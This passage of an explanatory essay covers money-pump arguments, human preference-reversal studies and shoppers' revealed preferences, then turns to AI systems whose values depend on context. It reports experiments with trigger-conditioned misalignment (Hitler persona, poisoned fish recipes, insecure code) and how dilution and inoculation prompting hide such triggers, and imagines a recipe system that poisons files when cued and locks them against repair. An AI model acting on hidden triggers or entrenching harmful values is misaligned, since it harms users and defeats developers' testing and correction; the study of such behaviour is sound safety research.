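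The third premise, informativeness, is that we would learn something useful from knowing that a system will maximise expected utility. Bales rejects it because an observer can describe any behaviour that way by choosing suitable utilities. To make a prediction, we would have to know something about what the system values, for example that its utility function is simple. He suggests that which goals a system will have may therefore matter more than whether it maximises expected utility.

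### Running the pump on people

Experiments on preference reversal test how losses affect people whose preferences depend on how they are asked. In the classic experiment, which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1968, people consider two bets, one with a large chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet when asked to pick, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each is worth.

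Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot but values the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safer bet because she prefers it, and then buys the safer bet back for $4. She ends up with no bet and a dollar less than she started with. Choosing and pricing act like the voucher holder's two contexts, and she carries the bet from one to the other.

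Economists have studied what happens when someone trades on these inconsistencies since at least Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. In a 1990 experiment, Chu and Chu forced anyone whose choices and prices conflicted through a losing cycle of trades. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who faced the same questions again and lost money each time they reversed quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided such losses on new pairs of bets.

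Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical questions, where nobody could lose money and the prizes included experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren later got the same effects by explaining money pumps to people with made-up examples, without taking their money. The loss itself may therefore have mattered less than the understanding that came with it.

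These results show that people can correct an inconsistency and carry the correction to cases where it doesn't pay, but not that they changed what they valued. A person can escape this pump by changing either her choice or her prices, and Loomes and colleagues report that people in the 2003 study mainly lowered their prices for the long shots. The later study by Cherry and Shogren found that participants also put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the reversal questions. They may have had one ranking all along and learned to set prices that matched it, or they may have become wary of quoting high prices for long shots.

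Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, support the idea that people have a single ranking. They re-examined data from earlier experiments and found that overall choices and prices agree more closely when the payment scheme rewards people for stating their true values. Under such schemes, a model in which people have stable preferences and make errors fits the data as well as any model could. If that is right, the woman in the example had one ranking all along and misjudged the price of the long shot, so the pump did not force her to reconcile two rankings.

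Outside the laboratory, people rarely lose money so obviously within minutes of a mistake. Loomes and colleagues think ordinary people encounter open money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door. They therefore ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited the inconsistencies. The gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up shrank as the market went on, but preference reversals did not decrease.

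In markets, people also lose money from only some of their errors. Suppose the highest bidders in an auction all pay the same price, and a woman who thinks a mug is worth $4 bids $6. If the price turns out to be $5, she loses a dollar and may bid less next time. If it is $7, she buys nothing, and if it is $3, she gets a bargain. She has no loss to learn from in either of these cases, so she can go on bidding $6.

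Changes in bids can also mislead us about values. Loomes and colleagues describe a study by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler of repeated ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers offered more as the rounds went on and sellers asked for less. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, buyers offered less and sellers asked for more. People moved towards whatever price they had just seen, which is hard to explain if they were discovering how much they had always valued a mug.

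### The money pump at the supermarket

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how much money a trader could in principle take from ordinary shoppers. It uses revealed preference, which infers what people like from what they buy. A shopper who buys basket x₁ when she could have afforded basket x₂ shows that she likes x₁ at least as much, and more if x₂ would have cost less. Her purchases conflict if she buys x₁ when x₂ is cheaper and, on another day, buys x₂ when x₁ is cheaper. Longer chains of purchases can conflict too.

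Write p₁·x₁ for the cost of basket x₁ at the prices on the day she bought it. The money pump index for two conflicting purchases is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂).

The numerator is the profit of a trader who buys each basket at the prices in force when the shopper bought the other one, then sells it to her. The denominator is what she spent.

Echenique and colleagues used two years of supermarket records from 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. At some point, 396 households made purchases that conflicted with each other. For these households the index averaged about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

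The figure overstates what households stood to lose because it covers only the periods that conflict, and the median number of conflicting pairs was 2 out of a possible 325. No trader was collecting the money either, and the economists describe the trader in their account as fictional. Another measure, which treats the inconsistency as wasted spending, gives a figure of 2 to 3 per cent.

Even these small conflicts may not be real, because the records give shelf prices rather than prices after coupons. When the economists allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the conflicts was big enough to rule out a consistent shopper. They note that the test tends to be too lenient, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large to reject consistency in even 5 per cent of cases.

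The original study averaged over cycles of at most four periods, because there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 periods. No known method for computing the exact average stays fast as the data grow. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates it by sampling. He puts a household's periods in a random order, takes 625 cycles from that order, and keeps the ones that conflict. He gives more weight to longer cycles because they turn up less often, and repeats the process about 1,200 times for most households. For the same 396 households, he gets an average of 6.07 per cent, against 6.10 per cent by the original method, so leaving out the longer cycles made almost no difference.

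Neither method distinguishes a mistake from a change of taste. The index assumes that each household has one ranking of baskets throughout. Suppose a woman prefers ice cream in summer and soup in winter, and buys ten of her preferred item each season. In summer ice cream costs $1.10 and soup $1, and in winter the prices are reversed. She spends $11 each season, when the other basket would have cost $10. Her index is (1 + 1)/22, or about 9 per cent, which is higher than average, although she got what she wanted both times. A shopkeeper could profit from her by buying ice cream in winter and keeping it in a freezer until summer.

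If each food cost 90 cents in its own season and $1 in the other, she would buy the same things and her index would be zero. In summer she would spend $9 on ice cream, and ten cans of soup would have cost $10, so her purchases would never conflict.

Echenique and colleagues argue that unstable tastes would produce a large index, and treat its small size as evidence that tastes are stable. They also found no sign of a seasonal taste for ice cream, as the index was 1.52 per cent between summer and winter and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring. But they acknowledge that prices might hide one, and cite evidence that groceries tend to be cheaper when demand for them peaks. In that case the households could have wanted quite different things in July and January, and the index could still have been small.

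## AI systems whose values depend on context

Households lose almost nothing by wanting different things in July and January, but context-dependent values could be a bigger problem in an AI system. Developers test a system in some situations and release it into others, so the tests can miss a harmful value that affects its choices only in certain situations. The debate over coherence bears on whether a capable system would keep or lose such a value as it became more consistent.

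### Shards

Training could produce context-dependent values because it rewards a system for what it does in particular situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on the same idea in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their view that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. In their theory, when someone sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations then bring those thoughts back.

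Psychologists would recognise much of this as conditioning. *Shard theory is it true for humans* makes that comparison, using Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch and later to go looking for it. It argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. If a parent convinces an older child that juice is bad for her teeth, she may want it less everywhere, including in places where she never had a bad experience with it. The theory could therefore overstate how far people's values depend on context, and AI systems might also learn top-down.

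Shard theory mostly describes shifting rankings, because what influences a decision depends on the agent's situation at the time. Turner mentions a shopper who plans to walk straight out of the grocery store, then passes the doughnuts and stops to stare. Before she sees them, she ranks leaving above lingering, and in front of them she reverses that ranking.

Picturing the doughnuts vividly enough while writing her list may also activate the shopper's shard, and she will then plan to stop for them. Her ranking would be the same at home and in the shop, which makes it a conditional preference. So whether a mind made of shards has one ranking or several depends partly on how well it can imagine situations it isn't in.

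Turner doesn't think shards stay in conflict. He imagines caring about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others, and daydreaming about dogs when he should be working. He does worse in life as a result and ends up with less of both. Both shards would do better under a different way of choosing, so he expects such a mind to settle on one, given time and enough ability to modify itself. He agrees that a wide range of shard-based minds would become expected-utility maximisers, but calls this a fairly mild claim. On his view, utility is a contextual yardstick that the agent makes for its own use, for instance to trade chances of eating ice cream against chances of making diamonds, rather than a goal it pursues everywhere.

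His example supports a steady exchange rate between dogs and diamonds, because both draw on the same hours. It gives the agent no reason to drop a concern for dogs that is triggered by a dog's presence. If the exchange rate itself depended on context, the agent would keep wasting hours, like the agent with opposite 80/20 splits of its money and time. Turner adds that the agent would become consistent mostly about situations it expects to meet, since working out what to do in bizarre ones wastes computation. Values that act only in rare situations would then be the last to be traded off consistently against the others.

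### Models with a trigger

Researchers have built language models whose bad behaviour depends on a cue. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In another paper that year, they trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 90 questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples without that format.

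The resulting model behaved normally until a question asked for that format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained this way. When questions asked for the special format, the models gave their name as "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of a standard set of open questions. Without the format, the researchers found nothing unusual.

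The 2026 paper was mainly about whether developers can remove such behaviour. In the most telling experiment, the researchers wrote 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 wholesome recipes for other dishes, and trained models on mixtures drawn from the two sets. They then asked the models standard questions and versions that hinted at the sea. A model trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Other mixtures and cues gave the results below.

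| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest ordinary chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requested for teaching | The request is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

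Diluting the bad examples therefore hid the behaviour more than it removed it. Even a model trained on 90 per cent insecure code looked nearly normal on the standard questions. Further training on ordinary chats did much better, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent with the cue, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. The effects also vary by model. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples showed almost no misalignment even when the question mentioned a class.

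Another remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the model an instruction during training that accounts for the odd behaviour, in the hope that the behaviour won't appear without the instruction. For the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this almost stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when it had no instruction, even in the special format. With the instruction, however, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent before. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought back the Hitler persona too. The remedy had replaced one trigger with a stronger one that included phrases not used in training.

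The answers recorded in these experiments fit a conditional preference and a shifting ranking equally well. They may not reflect any preference, since a model can produce hostile text without wanting anything to happen. But similar training might one day produce a system that does pursue results, so it matters how the pressure to be coherent would affect such a system.

### The trigger as a conditional preference

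Suppose a company has an AI system run a recipe website, and the system prefers poisoned recipes for fish and wholesome ones for everything else. It has these preferences whatever it is working on, so even during a conversation about cakes, it prefers that next Tuesday's fish recipe be poisoned.

Because this is one fixed, transitive ranking, no money pump can exploit it. The same is true of a simpler version, "when the cue is present, cause this result now". The system would have to budget money and time consistently between fish and other work, but it could do that and keep the harmful preference.

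Becoming more competent would not weaken this value and might make the system better at acting on it. If preparing for Tuesday during the conversation about cakes took little effort, the system would do it. It might also influence how often fish comes up, depending on how it valued the two contexts. Because the system holds the same ranking throughout, the developers could in principle discover that ranking in an ordinary conversation by asking about fish recipes, if the system answered honestly.

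### The trigger as a shifting ranking

Now suppose the cue changes how the system ranks the same future. A shared file holds a safe recipe for next Tuesday's newsletter. While the system is talking about fish, it prefers a poisoned version by the equivalent of 10 units of its computing budget. The rest of the time, it prefers the safe version by the same amount. Each edit uses 1 unit, and a unit is worth the same to the system in both contexts.

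On Monday morning a customer mentions trout, and the system poisons the recipe. That afternoon, while discussing cakes, it sees the file and repairs it. The system sends the same newsletter it would have sent if it had left the file alone, but it has lost 2 units. The voucher holder lost in the same way, except that here a file takes the place of the voucher and there is no trader. The system would lose nothing if its preferences conflicted only over its answers within each conversation, since the next conversation can't undo those.

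If the losses were frequent enough, the system would have a reason to settle the conflict between its two rankings. Suppose it adopted a fixed mixture of them, as the voucher holder could, with weight w on the fish ranking. The poisoned newsletter would then be worth 20w − 10 units more than the wholesome one. With w below 0.45, the losses stop because the system repairs the file in either context and never poisons it. The harmful value is gone if the system judges every future by the mixture, including its own answers. With w above 0.55, the losses also stop, but the system poisons the file even when it is discussing cakes, so the harmful value has spread from fish conversations to all conversations.

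Even if an agent weights contexts by how often they occur, a rare context can determine its overall preference if its preferences there are strong enough. Suppose that fish comes up in one conversation in 100, and that the system then prefers the poisoned version by 2,000 units. In all other conversations, it prefers the unpoisoned version by 10 units. The average over all conversations is 0.01 × 2,000 − 0.99 × 10, or 10.1 units in favour of poison.

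The system could also keep both rankings and edit shared files only in ways that are acceptable under both. The newsletter would stay wholesome, and anyone who asked about fish would still get a harmful answer. Of the system's options, this one ends the losses while giving up the least of what it wants in either context. It would also leave the harmful value in the context where the standard tests in the recipe experiment missed it. If wasted resources were the only pressure on the system to change, the harmful value seems most likely to stay confined to that context.

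Foresight adds another danger, because a system that knows it will repair the recipe in the afternoon might spend 1 extra unit to lock the file while the cue is present. It would be 8 units better off by its ranking at that moment, and the harm would become permanent. During an ordinary conversation, the same reasoning would lead it to lock the wholesome version or warn its developers about trout. The lock it installs depends on the context in which it first thinks of locking, which will usually be an ordinary one if the cue is rare.

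### Two prices for one claim

A language model's probabilities, like its values, can depend on context. The case for exploitability is stronger for probabilities, and several papers from 2026 examine it. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that ideal next-word training can leave a model open to a sure loss. This training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, so a perfectly trained model gives each continuation the probability it has in the training texts.

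Imagine that the training texts come from two authors in equal amounts. One always writes that a certain mountain is higher than another, and the other always denies it. Their styles differ, too. The first writes formally 80 per cent of the time and casually the rest, and the second does the reverse. Given a formal text, the chance that the first author wrote it is

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8.

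So a perfectly trained model gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and, by the same calculation, 0.2 when it is casual. Its answers are coherent within each style, because its probabilities for the claim and its opposite sum to 1. But a trader can charge the model 80 cents in a formal conversation for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, then buy an identical ticket from it for 20 cents in a casual conversation. The payouts cancel out whichever mountain is higher, so the trader keeps 60 cents.

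In general, if each author uses a characteristic style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the sure profit is ρ. More data or a larger model doesn't reduce it, because even ideal training gives this result. The proof assumes an artificial set of texts in which authors never change their minds, but it shows that the problem arises because next-word training never compares a model's answers to one question across two contexts.

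### When beliefs should change with context

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that reacting to style is good inference. In the training texts, style is evidence about who is writing, and therefore about what comes next. When the model answers questions from the public, though, the person asking chooses the style, and that choice is no evidence about the mountains. The model predicts its training texts correctly, but it is wrong to treat the same prediction as its belief about the world.

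Some wordings carry evidence. "Why did the bridge collapse?" is stronger evidence that the bridge collapsed than "Did the bridge collapse?", so a model that gives different probabilities after these two questions may be reasoning well. The trader's profit counts against a model only if the wordings are equivalent as far as the claim is concerned, and somebody has to judge whether they are. This is easy to judge for a translation and harder for a leading question.

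Changing one's mind in response to evidence doesn't by itself create a sure loss. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 50 per cent and thinks it equally likely to see clouds or a clear sky. It will move to 80 per cent if it sees clouds and to 20 per cent if it sees a clear sky. The two later forecasts average 50 per cent, so no one can be sure of profiting from the change. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls predictions coherent when today's prediction equals the average of the predictions the model expects to make after it updates.

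Suppose the model's forecast of rain is 50 per cent today, and will rise to 80 per cent after clouds but fall only to 40 after a clear sky. If the two skies are equally likely, the average of the later forecasts is 60 per cent, 10 points above today's. A trader buys a ticket from the model for 50 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and bets the model 20 cents at even odds that the sky will be clear. If clouds appear, he sells the ticket back for 80 cents and loses the bet. If the sky is clear, he sells the ticket back for 40 cents and wins the bet. He gains 10 cents in either case.

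Reason and colleagues calculate the largest loss a trader can guarantee the model will suffer when the betting rules limit each side's liability. If D is the distance between today's prediction and the expected later one, that loss is at most D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9 per cent. D can't exceed 1, so the limit is never more than half. The bound applies to any model that updates its predictions, but it concerns updating on new data, not rewording a question.

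An inconsistency that exposes a model to a sure loss in principle may also have little effect on what the model does. If the inconsistency raises the value of every available action by about the same amount, the model still picks the same action. In experiments by Reason and colleagues, inconsistent models did often choose different data to collect, depending on which of several supposedly equivalent formulas they used. How much this hurt performance depended mainly on how accurate the models were. Reason and colleagues conclude that incoherence is a warning sign but not conclusive evidence against a model.

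### Why beliefs are easier to exploit than values

Coffee at eight and coffee at eleven are different goods, but a ticket that pays $1 depending on a mountain's height is the same good whether someone buys it in a formal or a casual conversation. In both cases the payout depends on the same fact, and the dollar is worth the same to the buyer later.

A model that prices the ticket differently in two contexts therefore changes how it ranks a good that persists across them, as the voucher holder did. Context-dependent values produce this change only if the model changes its mind about one particular cup, whereas wording-dependent beliefs produce it whenever the model will bet on them.

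Real models fail in this way, though unevenly. Dragonevskiy asked four small models for the probabilities of related claims and calculated how much sure profit a trader could make by betting against them. He had decided in advance to drop the project if the typical profit within one question format was below 0.05 per unit staked, and it was below that for every model. He compared formats only afterwards, using a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. The average sure profit across the two formats was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model's losses were concentrated where it was unsure. The typical profit was zero on which country a city is the capital of, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers.

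He made the comparison after seeing the first results, so it is consistent with his theorem but does not test the theorem. He also found that the largest model was nearly certain of almost everything, so some of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models about future events, such as whether a film would get at least 95 per cent on a review site. They looked for three kinds of mistake: probabilities for exclusive possibilities that didn't add up to 1, a narrower event rated likelier than a broader one that contains it, and different probabilities for the same event under two descriptions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and mistake allowed a sure loss in more than half the cases. When they asked the questions in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10 per cent for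 Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller model.

The results suggest that the models have learned the rules of probability but cannot carry their earlier answers from one conversation to the next. Each model was tested on only 30 cases, and newer systems may do better. But the pattern suggests that some inconsistency across contexts disappears once the answers are side by side.

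Training can also reduce inconsistency between formats. Dragonevskiy penalised a small model both for the profit a trader could make from it and for being wrong about known facts. The average profit between formats was 0.04, against 0.12 for a model trained on the facts alone, and accuracy didn't suffer. In an earlier attempt with a weaker check on accuracy, some training runs produced models that gave every claim a probability near one half. Nobody could profit from inconsistencies in those models' answers, but the answers were useless. Those models became consistent by losing accuracy, just as the recipe system could become consistent by dropping the wrong ranking.

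### Would a partly aligned system stay that way?

People who work on AI safety call a system aligned if it pursues the values its developers intend. They disagree about whether a partly aligned system would remain so after thinking about its own values. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) put the question to forum readers. Miles Tidmarsh, answering for the pollsters, explained that they meant a system that reflects on its values while interacting with the world and doesn't change them much. His simplified example was a system that shares 70 per cent of our values in 2030 and still shares the same ones in 3030.

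Turner's remarks give one reason for optimism. An agent chooses its utility function using the values it already has, so it should reject any function whose foreseeable results look terrible to it. If half of what it wants is for dogs to be happy, it won't adopt a goal that it can see would fill the universe with tiny dog-like patterns. Its considered values should then mostly agree with its ordinary behaviour.

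A theorem gives agents a reason to reflect as well. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, show that, under quite general conditions, refining one's values has positive expected utility. In their example, a tree grower and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks that sharing it is worth no more than fighting over it. On reflection, the grower realises that she mainly wants the seeds and the baker that he mainly wants the rind. If she had valued sharing at 5 because she hadn't distinguished a division worth 7 from one worth 3, she can now ask for the better one and gain 2 units. Because 7 and 3 average 5, she didn't expect beforehand that reflection would change how she ranked sharing.

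This supports stability in a limited sense. Such an agent expects reflection to fill in its values and doesn't expect it to overturn them. But it measures the gain by its own refined values, and the people relying on it may have wanted some details filled in differently. London and Mohseni also set aside experiences that transform what an agent cares about.

One respondent to the poll thought stability very unlikely and worried about what AI systems will experience in use. Future systems will probably keep learning after release, and many will work in parts of the economy where they repeatedly see principles give way to profit. Thinking carefully about its values before release may not prepare a system for this.

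Other sceptics think the danger comes from reflection itself. A system that does long tasks must be able to abandon a failing approach and go back to the goal behind it. Because this skill is useful at every level, the system may apply it to its top-level instruction and question why it follows instructions at all. It might also imagine situations far from its training, such as running a country, and apply its values there. If those values are a collection of habits suited to particular situations, the results could be strange. A chatbot made to resolve a thousand cases in which helpfulness conflicts with honesty or with avoiding harm might favour different values in different cases, then adopt a general rule that its makers would never have accepted.

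People are a partial counterexample to the argument that a system able to drop failed plans will also question its larger aims. Most people are good at dropping a failed plan for dinner and much worse at asking whether they are in the right career. Critics reply that people rarely question their careers because their careers rarely fail outright. Developers want AI systems to work on very hard problems, where whole approaches will fail often, so the systems would be pushed to question their larger aims more often than people are. Some who accept this worry propose limiting which goals a system reconsiders, since values that survive unlimited reflection may be too hard to instil.

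Turner's critics also argue that shards may not be very clever and could pick a bad utility function by mistake, or one that suits the AI and not us. They add that competition might force systems to become stricter maximisers before they had worked out what to maximise. The risk of a mistake is a particular problem for Turner's argument, which relies on the agent foreseeing what a goal leads to. Values with rare triggers operate in situations the agent has hardly met, where it can foresee little.

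A partly aligned system could therefore be stable in its ordinary work and still change when a cue appears, or turn out to have been different all along. Reflection might help if it brings the system's conflicting judgments together, as a single dialogue did for the forecasts. But forecasts have to agree with each other and with the facts, and no fact settles whether the recipe system should keep its ranking with the cue or its ranking without it. If the cue also changes how the system reflects, reviews during a conversation about cakes and a conversation about trout could each confirm the ranking the system started with.
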